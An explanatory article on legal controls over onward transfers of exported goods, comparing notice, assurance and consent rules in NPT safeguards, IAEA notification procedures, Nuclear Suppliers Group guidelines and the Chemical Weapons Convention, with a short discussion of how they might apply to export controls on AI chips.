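# Prior Consent and Notification for Onward Transfers: Nuclear Supply Agreements and AI Chips

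## Retransfers, consent and notice: the basic terms

A retransfer is the transfer of an imported item to a third country. Governments that export sensitive goods usually want some control over retransfers, because otherwise a carefully chosen customer could resell to anyone. They therefore attach a condition to the original sale, which can range from a duty to notify the exporting government to a ban on any retransfer. Nuclear suppliers have used such conditions for half a century, and the United States now applies a similar control to the chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

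Suppose state A sells reactor fuel to state B, and some years later B wants to send part of it to state C. A is the supplier, B is the recipient, and B's shipment to C is the retransfer, or "re-export" in US export law. A negotiated with B but may have no agreement with C, which may be a country A would never have sold to. By then the fuel is in B, so A can't physically stop the shipment. Any influence A has over it comes from terms set before the first delivery or from B's wish to keep buying.

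### Five rules, from notice to ban

A and B can write the clause on onward transfers in five basic ways. The table ranks them by how much power anyone other than B has to prevent the shipment.

| Rule | Who must act | Who can stop the retransfer | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | B tells A, or an international body | Nobody but B and C | B may ship |
| Passed-on assurances | C accepts the conditions that B accepted | C, by declining them | From A, nothing; from C, that B may not ship |
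| Notice with objection | B gives notice and waits; A objects in time or not at all | A, until the waiting period ends | B may ship |
| Prior consent | B asks; A answers | A, by refusing or by not answering | B may not ship |
| Ban | Nobody | The rule leaves no decision to make | B may not ship |

Notification tells A about a transfer and gives it some time to protest, but does not let A decide whether the transfer goes ahead. The notice need not go to A. States that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, of larger exports of nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the IAEA's response may not delay the shipment.

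Under passed-on assurances, if B promised A that it would keep the fuel out of weapons and open to inspection, C must make the same promises before B ships it. A does not get to choose C, so B can ship to any country willing to sign, even one whose promises A doesn't trust. Drafters can easily overlook whom C makes its promises to. If C makes them only to B, A has no direct claim on C when something goes wrong and has to rely on B to press the complaint.

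Notice with objection and prior consent both let A stop any shipment it dislikes, but they differ in what happens when A does not respond in time. If a notice clause has a 30-day waiting period and an official in A mislays the file, the fuel can go to C when the period ends. Under prior consent, the same mistake blocks the shipment, perhaps for years, even though no one has decided that it was a bad idea. One remedy for such delays is advance consent, where A agrees once to a whole class of future retransfers and B need not ask each time.

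A consent clause can also cover copies of the goods supplied. Under an older text of the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment*, which covers items with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, suppliers secure a consent right over the items and "any replica thereof". Without those words, B could copy a machine and sell the copy without the supplier's consent.

A treaty can also ban retransfer outright. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state party may send the most tightly controlled chemicals only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them to a third state. A supplier cannot waive such a ban for a friendly customer, because the parties would have to amend the treaty.

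The ranking reflects each rule's formal power, not its results. A passed-on assurance that obliges C to admit inspectors may stop more shipments than a right to object that A never uses. Most regimes combine rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its ban with a duty on both states to notify the treaty's secretariat 30 days before the first, lawful transfer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which consists of 48 exporting governments, has a "trigger list" of specially designed nuclear items whose export requires IAEA inspection in the receiving state. Its members ask for passed-on assurances on everything on the list and keep a consent right for the most sensitive items.

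### Who holds the right, and whom it binds

So far A has held the power to object or consent. A treaty could instead give that power to a treaty body, which is an organisation or committee that states set up to carry out their agreement.

A supplier with a consent right makes its own decision, and its reasons may include commercial or political ones. Its right covers only what it supplied and anything produced from it. If two suppliers contributed to the same fuel, B may need consent from both. A treaty body could cover every listed item, whoever made it, and apply one set of criteria to all applicants. But a body with many members needs a voting rule, and that rule affects what happens when a member stays silent. If decisions must be unanimous, any member can block a shipment under prior consent by withholding its vote. Under notice with objection, the objection also needs every vote, so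 a single member, such as C's closest ally, can let the shipment go ahead by refusing to object.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is not a treaty body in this sense. By its own account, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it takes no collective decisions on export licences. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on applications under its own law. The IAEA comes closer under its older safeguards system, from the 1960s. The texts in the NPT Briefing Book show that, under this system, inspected material may not leave a state until the Agency is satisfied that one of several conditions holds, for instance that it has arranged to inspect the material at the destination. The Agency can therefore hold up a shipment if none of the conditions is met, but not because it considers C an undesirable customer.

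Drafters also have to decide whom the rule binds. A promise between governments binds B as a state, and B then has to stop its own companies from breaking it. If a power company in B ships the fuel to C anyway, A must complain to B's government, and its remedies are diplomatic, such as ending supply. A licence condition binds a company. A's export authority lets the company ship on stated terms and can penalise it for violating them, provided that the company or its assets are within reach of A's courts. But a company cannot commit its government, and a licence condition on an exporter in A does not by itself oblige B to do anything.

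Under the supplier guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a consent right must rest on government-to-government assurances, and suppliers should also have domestic licensing rules and penalties. US law requires both a licence for exports of nuclear material and a cooperation agreement with the receiving country, according to a comparison of national export regimes by the law firm Pillsbury. Those agreements contain language on US consent to certain retransfers.

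### Why reactor fuel needs watching

The uranium in most reactor fuel could not make a bomb without further enrichment. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for a typical power reactor, and the same technology can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer.

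The IAEA's "effective kilogram" reflects how steeply the concern rises with enrichment. For uranium enriched to one per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of fuel at 4 per cent comes to 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, while one kilogram at 90 per cent comes to 0.81. Weight for weight, the highly enriched uranium counts about five hundred times as much. Plutonium counts at its full weight.

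Suppliers care about spent fuel because it contains plutonium. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its uranium turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or handle, but a reprocessing plant can chemically separate the plutonium, which is then far easier to move. The fuel A sold to B therefore becomes more dangerous after B uses it. A clause written with only fresh fuel in mind would cover the wrong material, and a retransfer to C for reprocessing may matter more than the original sale.

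### What safeguards verify

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on civil nuclear material. Their sole purpose is to verify that nobody diverts material from peaceful uses to nuclear explosives. Article III.1 of the NPT, reproduced in *Text of the Treaty* by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), requires every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty to accept them. Non-nuclear-weapon states are all countries except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

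The method is bookkeeping with independent checks. The state divides its facilities into zones, measures the material entering and leaving each one, and reports the figures. Inspectors compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements, supplemented by seals and surveillance. Their technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each zone over a given period, with a margin of error. The stated objective is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of being caught. Inspectors can report a diversion but cannot physically prevent one.

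Older agreements put only particular supplied items under inspection. Full-scope safeguards, which the NPT introduced, cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Under the standard agreement, the Agency ends safeguards on the fuel in B once C takes responsibility for it, and what happens next depends on C's agreement. The Agency also keeps one inventory for each state, covering all the material there "irrespective of its origin". Safeguards can therefore show that fuel in C is still fuel, but not whether A agreed to the retransfer. To pursue that question, A needs its own clause and its own records.

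### Article III.2 and the suppliers' response to 1974

Under Article III.2 of the NPT, each party also undertakes not to export nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. The same rule applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce such material, with the safeguards covering the material involved.

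In the case of A, B and C, this duty applies to A when it sells to B. If B is a party to the treaty, the duty also applies to B when it ships to C, because B is then an exporter. If C has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, it should already have full-scope safeguards, so the condition is easy to meet. The case is harder if B is outside the treaty, because Article III.2 does not bind it and only A's terms of sale can.

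In 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began closing that gap by trying to agree on what the undefined phrase "especially designed or prepared" covered and on common terms of export. Its 2026 working paper, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), lists the resulting conditions. One is that nobody is to re-export a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on it. This is a passed-on assurance with a single term, and it gives A no right to refuse.

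Article III.2 also does not mention the original supplier's consent. It covers neither technology, such as reactor designs, nor dual-use equipment, as Argentina pointed out on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in a 2022 statement that the NPT Briefing Book also reprints.

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had misused what it received rather than retransferring it, but the test showed suppliers that their terms of sale were too weak. A supplier could not easily tighten its terms alone, because buyers who disliked them could go to a competitor. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. Other governments joined over the next three years, and the talks included states outside the NPT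 as well as members of the Zangger Committee. The participants became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines in 1978.

### AI chips

An AI chip is an advanced processor, of the kind that export controls cover, that developers use to train or run AI models. It performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the developer of a leading model may link many thousands of them in one data centre. Governments care where the chips go because computing power limits which models a state or company can train and how many copies it can run, and the models have military, intelligence and hacking uses. Few firms can make the best chips, so they are also easier to control than software and research papers, which cross borders as files. But nuclear practice fits chips only loosely. They are commercial goods sold in very large numbers, and no international agency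 keeps accounts of them as the IAEA does of plutonium. A customer in C can also rent computing time on chips that never leave B, and a clause about retransfers does not apply because no retransfer takes place.

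## What a notice-only rule does

One notice-only rule already in use requires B to notify the IAEA before it ships reactor fuel to C. The rule is part of the standard agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) and which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 12 creates the duty to notify, and paragraphs 91 to 97 set out the procedure. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017) is the model for the detailed deadlines and forms that each state also agrees with the IAEA.

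### Which shipments need a notice

B must give advance notice of any shipment of safeguarded material above one effective kilogram. This unit counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use, so the threshold in ordinary kilograms varies enormously between materials.

| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | about 1.2 kg |
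| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent, as in typical reactor fuel | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium, or uranium depleted to 0.5 per cent or less | 20 tonnes |

B must also notify the Agency if it splits a shipment to C into lots that are each below the threshold but together exceed it within three months. B could still send 0.9 kilograms of plutonium every four months without advance notice. The Agency would learn of those shipments later, because B must report exports in its regular accounts within 30 days of the end of the month.

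Some exports need to be reported only after they happen. One example is uranium that is not yet pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, such as typical ore concentrate. If the material is going to a non-nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use, B tells the Agency its quantity, composition and destination. In its guidance to states, the Agency asks for this report within 30 days after the export. The standard agreement does not require notices for equipment. States that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a later supplement that gives the Agency more information and access, report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The Agency might therefore not learn until the end of May about a centrifuge part that was exported on 1 January.

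### From contract to delivery

Suppose B wants to send C a tonne of fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, which is above the threshold. B sends its notice after concluding the contract with C, and normally at least two weeks before workers prepare the fuel for shipping. The deadline depends on when the fuel is packed, not when it leaves, so that inspectors can examine it before it is in closed containers.

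The notice identifies the material, its expected quantity and composition, and the part of B's accounts it will leave. It also gives the destination state, the place and dates of packing, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which C will take responsibility. The IAEA's model form adds the means of transport and, if known, whether the containers can be sealed. The form has no line for the original supplier, that supplier's consent or C's intended use of the fuel, so an official reading it could not tell whether A had attached conditions to the sale.

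If giving the full two weeks' notice would delay the shipment, B may give shorter notice by telephone or cable and send the form afterwards, provided the Agency still has time to act.

Responsibility for the fuel passes from B to C at a point they agree on, such as a port or C's reactor, and no later than the fuel's arrival at its destination. One state is therefore always responsible, and countries the fuel only crosses take on no responsibility. Until responsibility passes, B must file a special report if unusual circumstances, including a significant delay, suggest that fuel may have been lost.

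If the material will not be under safeguards in C, B must arrange for C to confirm to the Agency, within three months of taking responsibility for the material, that the transfer took place. According to the IAEA's guidance, this applies in practice to exports to nuclear-weapon states. The confirmation records where the material went but doesn't cover what C does with it afterwards.

### What the IAEA may do with the notice

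After receiving the notice, the Agency tells B whether it intends to inspect. With 24 hours' warning, its inspectors may visit any packing site named in the notice. There they can identify the fuel, measure it if possible, and seal the containers so that they are hard to open without leaving traces. C sends its own notice, due a week before unpacking under the model arrangements, and inspectors can check the consignment again when C opens it.

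The Agency cannot make B wait. Under paragraph 93, the transfer "shall not be delayed in any way" by anything the Agency does or contemplates in response to the notice. Paragraph 96 applies the same rule to C's unpacking. If no inspector can get there in time, the fuel leaves without an inspection. Some older IAEA agreements make transfers conditional, but the drafters left this feature out of the standard agreement.

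The Agency's governing body, the Board of Governors, has wider powers under paragraphs 18 and 19. It can call on a state to take urgent action needed for verification, and it can report a state, ultimately to the UN Security Council, if the Agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. Arguably, the Board could use the first power to ask B to hold a suspicious shipment, since paragraph 93 forbids only delays that result from the notice. But the Board would need a reason connected with verification, and a general distrust of C would not be enough.

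The notice may also fail to reach the original supplier, the government that cares most about it. Paragraph 5 forbids the Agency to share what it learns under the agreement with any other state, apart from necessary disclosures to the Board. If A sold B the fuel, A has no right to hear from the Agency that B is about to send it to C. If A wants a warning, it has to write a duty to notify into its own agreement with B.

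### Matching the two states' reports

After delivery, B's accounts should show an export and C's a receipt, and the Agency tries to match them. It keeps the material on an "export account" for B until it has confirmation that C has taken responsibility. Twice a year it sends B a list of the transfers it could not match.

Joseph Nardi, who headed the IAEA section that processed safeguards data, reported in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* in 1986 that the Agency had matched 98 or 99 per cent of the international shipment records for each year from 1982 to 1984. Staff did most of the matching by hand, and computers made only 27 per cent of the matches for 1984. The matching was also slow. At the end of May 1986 the Agency had matched 91 per cent of the records for 1985 and 47 per cent of those for 1986 so far, partly because material spends time in transit and recipients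 had up to two months to report it. By the time the Agency can tell a mismatch from an ordinary delay, the material may have been in C for months.

Thirty years of better computers did little to improve the matching of foreign transfers. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) says that states report about 500,000 domestic and foreign transfers a year. The Agency's software matched about 95 per cent of the domestic ones but only 25 per cent of the foreign ones. Foreign transfers are hard to match because the software needs both states to identify a batch in the same way, and recipients often use their own name for it. Nardi gives the example of an exporter that enters the wrong country code while the importer uses a different batch name. Staff then have to work out that the two records describe one shipment.

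These are clerical problems, and neither Nardi nor Gilligan and colleagues describe a mismatch that exposed a secret transfer. The shipments from 1982 to late 1985 that remained unmatched involved far less material than a bomb would need. This is some evidence that the accounts were sound, but it doesn't show how many illicit transfers the prospect of matching deterred. It also suggests that a body receiving notices will spend most of its time correcting honest mistakes. Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving mismatches open for years or even decades. If a regime tolerates a large backlog, a dishonest exporter could hide an illicit transfer in it.

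The threshold affects this workload. States' 20,670 shipment records for 1985 included only 42 physical shipments of unirradiated plutonium, totaling 1,051 kilograms, and Nardi mentions other shipments of milligram samples. The Agency had begun to process these tiny quantities separately so that staff could handle the important shipments promptly. A very low threshold makes the records more complete but makes the important shipments harder to find.

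### Notice combined with stronger rules

Governments rarely rely on notice alone for their most dangerous exports. In the nuclear case, B must also meet the safeguards condition in Article III.2 of the NPT, and B's own law may require an export licence. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires notice of exports above one effective kilogram that already have an export licence. The US government can stop an export by refusing the licence, although the IAEA has no power to refuse the shipment.

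The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its 30-day notice with an outright ban on retransfer for Schedule 1 chemicals, the class it controls most tightly. It also bars a state from possessing more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body.

Those limits make the notice more useful. If B announced that it had imported material from A and was sending it to C, the notice would be evidence of a violation. A nuclear notice with the same content would not be, because the standard agreement allows B to re-export the fuel. Officials need a substantive rule to compare a notice with, and the stricter the rule, the more they can learn from a truthful notice.

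Drafters must also leave time for a notice to travel from a company to its government and then to the treaty body. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires companies to report Schedule 1 exports 45 days ahead, according to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*. That gives the government about two weeks before the treaty's deadline. For medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, companies need to give only three days' notice. Companies must still get an export licence where US law requires one, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

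### Is notice enough on its own?

Giving notice is a small burden for an exporter. B fills in a form, keeps to its schedule and still makes its own decisions, which probably makes governments readier to accept the rule. The body that receives the notices has more work to do, and how much more depends on the number of transfers and the quality of the reports. The nuclear notice also seems to require little work partly because it relies on an inspection system that exists anyway. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations. Without inspectors, a treaty body would have only B's and C's word for what was in the containers.

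A second attraction of a notice rule is that it can treat states equally. B sends the same form whether C is A's ally or its rival, and nobody has to declare a country untrustworthy. Under a consent rule, A could favour its friends or protect its own companies. But equal treatment requires a notice rule that binds every state, and the nuclear one does not. The nuclear-weapon states have no duty to sign the standard agreement, though they chose to notify the IAEA of their nuclear trade with other countries. In a letter circulated by the IAEA, for example, China promised to report planned exports of more than one effective kilogram to non-nuclear-weapon states.

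This exception matters because the nuclear-weapon states took part in most international transfers, as Nardi noted in 1986. Three decades later, Gilligan and colleagues found that these states' voluntary reporting still caused mismatches, since one state may report a shipment that the other omits. A treaty that exempted its largest exporters would have the same gap in its records.

The value of those records depends on B and C reporting independently. If B conceals a shipment that C reports, the mismatch exposes the omission. If they agree on a false account, their reports will match, and only a physical check could reveal the truth. If neither reports the shipment, there is nothing to compare. B's next stocktaking should still come up short, but the inventory and the inspectors would show that without the notice rule.

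The case against notice alone is strongest when everyone obeys the rule. For example, B might truthfully announce a shipment of separated plutonium to C, which accepts safeguards but whose neighbours suspect it of wanting a bomb. Inspectors measure the plutonium, seal the containers and watch them leave. The two weeks allow time for diplomacy in principle, but B has already signed the contract, and the Agency may not tell A or C's neighbours about the shipment. This objection is much weaker if another rule already prohibits the worst transfers, or if the notice goes to a government with influence over B while B can still easily change its mind.

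A smuggler won't send notice, but a smuggler won't ask for consent either, so every rule that relies on exporters coming forward has this weakness. A duty to notify at least makes failing to notify a violation, which is easier to prove than a bad motive. Whether anyone discovers the violation depends on how well somebody already knew what B had.

Iran shows the limits of such knowledge. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as of 3 September 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports on any of its safeguarded facilities since the military attacks on the country that June. The Agency knew what Iran had declared earlier, so it could see at once that reports were missing. But it could not tell from their absence where the material was, and it warned that the longer it went without verifying the stocks, the less able it would be to rule out diversion.

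Notices may help more against theft from lawful shipments, where somebody expects the material to arrive. Since 1993, more than half of the thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material that states have reported to the IAEA took place during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The figures include radioactive sources, which the export notice does not cover, so they are weak evidence about plutonium or enriched uranium. But when a shipment has a notified arrival date and a recipient who must account for it, a theft in transit should be discovered much sooner than if nobody had announced the shipment.

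## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks of recipients

The IAEA does not tell A what B plans to ship, so A has to get any promises it wants from B before the first sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines set out which promises its members should ask for. Part 1 covers the trigger list and gives the rules on retransfer in paragraph 9. Part 2 covers dual-use goods and has a separate consent rule.

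The IAEA published the current revision of Part 1, INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, on 21 April 2026, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Paragraph 9 still contains the retransfer rules, and its wording did not change between the 2016 revision and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). The lists of controlled items change more often. The group posts changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years, and each government chooses which of those dates to act on. Members can therefore apply different lists for a while, so a supply contract should specify which version it uses.

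### Assurances for everything on the list

Under paragraph 9(a), A should sell B a trigger-list item only if B assures A that it will get the same assurances from C that A required of B before sending the item to C. C must exclude any use that would result in a nuclear explosive and promise substitute safeguards in case its agreement with the IAEA ends. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, supplier and recipient should work out their own verification measures, and a recipient that rejects them should return the items on request. The paragraph doesn't specify whether C would have to return them to A or to B.

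C's assurances include one about its own retransfers, so the duty continues if C later ships to a fourth state. The duty also covers trigger-list items that B makes using a plant, equipment or technology from A. If B uses a fuel factory supplied by A to make fuel for C, C must give the assurances even though A never owned the fuel.

The guidelines' safeguards conditions cover exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, but the retransfer rules apply to transfers "to any State". A supplier should therefore ask nuclear-weapon states such as France or China for the same promise about onward shipments that it asks of other recipients.

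### When B needs A's consent

Paragraph 9(b) adds a consent right in three situations:

- B does not require full-scope safeguards as a condition of its own exports. B then needs A's consent to retransfer any trigger-list item, or to transfer one that it made with A's plant, equipment or technology.
- The item is a plant, equipment or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, or a plant or equipment of the same type derived from what A supplied.
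- The item is heavy water or material usable in nuclear weapons. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a state can produce plutonium without first enriching uranium.

The rule about full-scope safeguards depends on whether B requires them of its customers, not on whether B has accepted them itself. If B requires them, A can expect C to meet roughly the standard that A would have set. If B does not, A decides for itself. The other two rules apply however strict B's export policy is, because the items they cover are so sensitive.

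Ordinary reactor fuel is not on the list of sensitive items. If B requires full-scope safeguards from its customers, paragraph 9 allows it to ship A's 4 per cent fuel to C without asking A, as long as C gives the assurances.

Summaries of the guidelines often obscure this. The British government's guidance, *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*, includes among the standard assurances a promise not to re-export the item or its products without British consent, with no exception for less sensitive items. An older page, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How does the NSG achieve its aims through the Guidelines?*, describes the consent promise just as broadly. The group's May 2026 account of itself, which the IAEA circulated, limits the promise to specific items named in paragraph 9. Britain can ask for more because paragraph 4(e) lets suppliers add their own conditions, and bilateral agreements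 often go further too. But a drafter who wants consent rights over ordinary fuel has to include them explicitly, because a reference to paragraph 9 won't cover it.

### A pump, a copied plant and some plutonium

Suppose A sells B a pump that drives coolant through a reactor core, and B later wants to sell the pump to C. The rules apply only if the pump is on the trigger list. The original list, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), covered only pumps for liquid-metal coolant, which most power reactors do not use. The Zangger Committee, whose list the group tries to keep in line with its own, made a "significant modification" to its pump entry in 1994, according to the NPT Briefing Book. If the pump is on the list, C must give the assurances. Because a reactor pump is not enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water equipment,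 B needs A's consent only if B doesn't require full-scope safeguards from its customers.

A centrifuge enrichment plant is a harder case. Suppose A gives B the design for one, B builds it, and B then builds a copy for C. B needs A's consent even if none of the copy's parts came from A. But B may say that the copy is its own work, and A would then have to show that the design derives from the one it supplied.

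The 1978 guidelines used a presumption to deal with a similar problem. If B started up another plant of the same type within an agreed period of at least 20 years, suppliers would treat it as using A's technology, and B could not argue otherwise. Any plant that used gas centrifuges counted as the same type. The presumption determined which plants inside B had to accept safeguards, so it would not have settled a dispute about an export to C. The 18 paragraphs of the 2023 text contain no such presumption. A presumption like this is useful to a drafter because A need not prove copying, but it also covers a plant that B designed independently.

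Today's guidelines put more emphasis on preventing B from copying the plant in the first place. For established enrichment methods, suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and should seek terms that do not permit B to replicate the plant. Before B receives any enrichment technology, it must also be in full compliance with the NPT, follow the guidelines itself, and have an agreement with A that covers retransfer. If B follows the guidelines, it should hold C to the same criteria.

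The rule seems clearest for separated plutonium. If A supplied the plutonium, B needs A's consent to send it to C, whatever B's export policy is and even if C is a nuclear-weapon state. Small shipments also need consent. The 1978 list exempted plutonium only if exports to a country stayed below 50 grams in 12 months. By that standard, B would need A's consent for the 0.9-kilogram shipments that don't require advance notice to the IAEA.

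The text is less clear if A supplied a reactor or its fuel, and B itself separated the plutonium. Paragraph 9(b) requires consent for a "retransfer" of weapons-usable material, but A never transferred any plutonium. Unlike the other two consent rules, 9(b) does not explicitly extend to items derived from A's supplies. Plutonium produced in A's reactor still comes under 9(a), so C must at least give the assurances. Plutonium produced from A's fuel in B's own reactor may not come under either rule, because 9(a) covers the products of supplied plants, equipment and technology but does not mention the products of supplied material. A could reply that the plutonium was part of the spent fuel, which is still the fuel A sold. That argument is reasonable, but A would be unwise to depend on it.

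### Paragraph 8 and mutual agreement

Paragraph 8 gives A a way to settle the question in advance. In agreements to supply nuclear material, or plants that produce weapons-usable material, suppliers should include provisions "calling for mutual agreement" with the recipient on how it may reprocess, store, alter, use, transfer or retransfer the weapons-usable material involved. Under such a provision, B would have to reach an agreement with A about separating plutonium from A's fuel, even if the plutonium never left B.

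The guidelines do not specify what happens if A and B fail to agree, so the drafters of the supply agreement have to decide. If the supply agreement bars B from reprocessing until both have agreed, A in effect has a right of prior consent. If it only commits A and B to seek agreement, B can hold talks, wait for them to fail and reprocess anyway.

Suppliers also have discretion, since they should include the provisions "whenever appropriate and practicable". A government eager for a reactor contract could decide that including them was inappropriate or impracticable. The 1978 version was slightly weaker, as suppliers only had to "endeavour" to include them.

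### Who gives the promise, and whether B can keep it

Under paragraph 9(c), the consent right must rest on assurances between governments, given for the original transfer. In a note that the IAEA circulated in 1996, Russia adopted this rule and stated that its purpose was to ensure the consent rights. In practice, governments exchange assurances for less sensitive items as well. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices*, every item on the trigger list requires government assurances, and exchanging them lets the two governments verify that the export and its intended use are legitimate.

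British officials may ask for the assurances in a formal diplomatic note or rely on ones the other government has already given. A request normally names the exporter and the recipient and describes the goods. The other government may then question its nuclear regulator or the buyer before it answers. The British guidance advises most exporters to allow four months, though a small fraction of cases take more than a year. The group's guidelines set no deadline. Britain needs the assurances before it issues the licence, so the sale cannot go ahead if the buyer's government never replies.

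A government can also make a promise in good faith and then fail to keep it because it can't effectively stop its companies from exporting. Under paragraph 9(d), suppliers "should consider restraint" if weak export controls in B create a risk of retransfers that break B's assurances. A only has to consider holding back. The standard for these controls comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have effective export controls. In 2005, the group made a recipient's export controls a criterion of supply. Paragraph 16 adds that suppliers should, where appropriate, stress to recipients the need for such controls, and it encourages suppliers to offer help.

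### Dual-use goods

Paragraph 7 of the group's guidelines for dual-use goods, such as machine tools and furnaces, requires a supplier to obtain a right of consent over onward transfers of all listed items and copies of them, but only when it sells to a country "not adhering to the Guidelines". If B adheres, A can sell it a machine tool without asking for a say over where the tool goes next. The guidelines rely on B to assess C as A would have.

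This resembles the trigger-list rule about states that do not require full-scope safeguards. In both cases, A keeps a veto because it cannot count on B's own export policy. But the dual-use rule doesn't require an assurance from B's government, so A could accept one from the buyer if A's own law allows. The rule also covers only retransfers to a third country, so B's company can resell the tool at home without A's consent.

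The explanation of terms in the dual-use guidelines does not define "adhering", and a state can announce its own adherence. India and Pakistan did so by letter within ten days of each other in May 2016, as the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* records. Neither belongs to the group or the NPT. On a literal reading, the letters relieved suppliers of the need to ask either state for a consent right over dual-use goods, though a supplier can still ask for one or refuse the sale. A treaty that makes consent depend on adherence should specify who decides whether a state adheres.

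### What changed after 1978

The consent right was narrower in the original guidelines, and several of today's conditions did not exist.

| Subject | 1978 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that the retransfer rules cover | To non-nuclear-weapon states | To any state |
| Safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state | On what A supplied | On all peaceful nuclear activities |
| Consent because of B's export policy | None | Any trigger-list item, if B does not require full-scope safeguards |
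| Consent for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production | Plants, "major critical components" and technology | Plants, equipment and technology |
| Consent for materials | Heavy water and weapons-usable material | The same |
| Government assurances to secure the consent right | Not specified | Required |
| Enrichment above 20 per cent in a supplied plant | Only with A's consent | A should seek a binding promise that B will not do it |

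The change from "major critical components" to "equipment" significantly widened the consent requirement. For a centrifuge plant, the 1978 text defined the critical components as the centrifuge assemblies. Special compressors for uranium gas were on the trigger list, so their retransfer required assurances, but B could normally pass on a single compressor without A's consent, which it would need today.

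The enrichment limit is now closer to a ban than it was in 1978, when a supplier could allow a recipient to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent if it told the IAEA. The 2023 text has no such exception, although suppliers are only asked to "seek" the recipient's promise to stay within the limit.

The group took longest to agree on requiring full-scope safeguards. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland argued for this requirement in letters sent with the 1978 guidelines. The group adopted it in 1992 but exempted contracts and agreements made before 3 April of that year. The consent rule for states with laxer export policies depends on this standard, so it could not have existed in its present form before 1992.

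### How much legal weight the guidelines have

The guidelines are not legally binding. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, attributes members' compliance to a shared political commitment. The group's May 2026 account describes national licensing decisions as the right of every state, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. The other members cannot vote to stop a sale that A wants to approve, even if they all dislike it.

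Paragraph 9 therefore affects B only through A. A's government has to put the guidelines into its licensing practice and then obtain the assurances from B. If A never asks for them, B has promised nothing, and the other members cannot accuse it of breaking a promise. A government may also need new laws before it can fully apply the guidelines. When the group published its first guidelines, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each announced that they could not yet fully apply the principles on technology transfer because they lacked the laws to do so.

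The members do have some influence over each other. If one believes that a recipient has violated an understanding based on the guidelines, the members should consult promptly. Until the consultations end, no member should undercut measures that another might take, and each should consider suspending its own trigger-list exports to that recipient. They should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with the recipient. For dual-use goods, a member that refuses an export notifies the others, so the buyer can't simply turn to a member that doesn't know about the refusal. The others should not approve such a transfer without first consulting the member that refused, but they can still approve it afterward.

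An informal arrangement has some advantages over a treaty. Members can revise their lists every year without asking parliaments to ratify the changes. Common terms also make it harder for a buyer to play suppliers off against each other. The governments that issued the 1978 guidelines wrote that they wanted to remove safeguards and assurances "from the field of commercial competition". But any change to the guidelines requires unanimous consent, so one member can stop the others from tightening paragraph 9.

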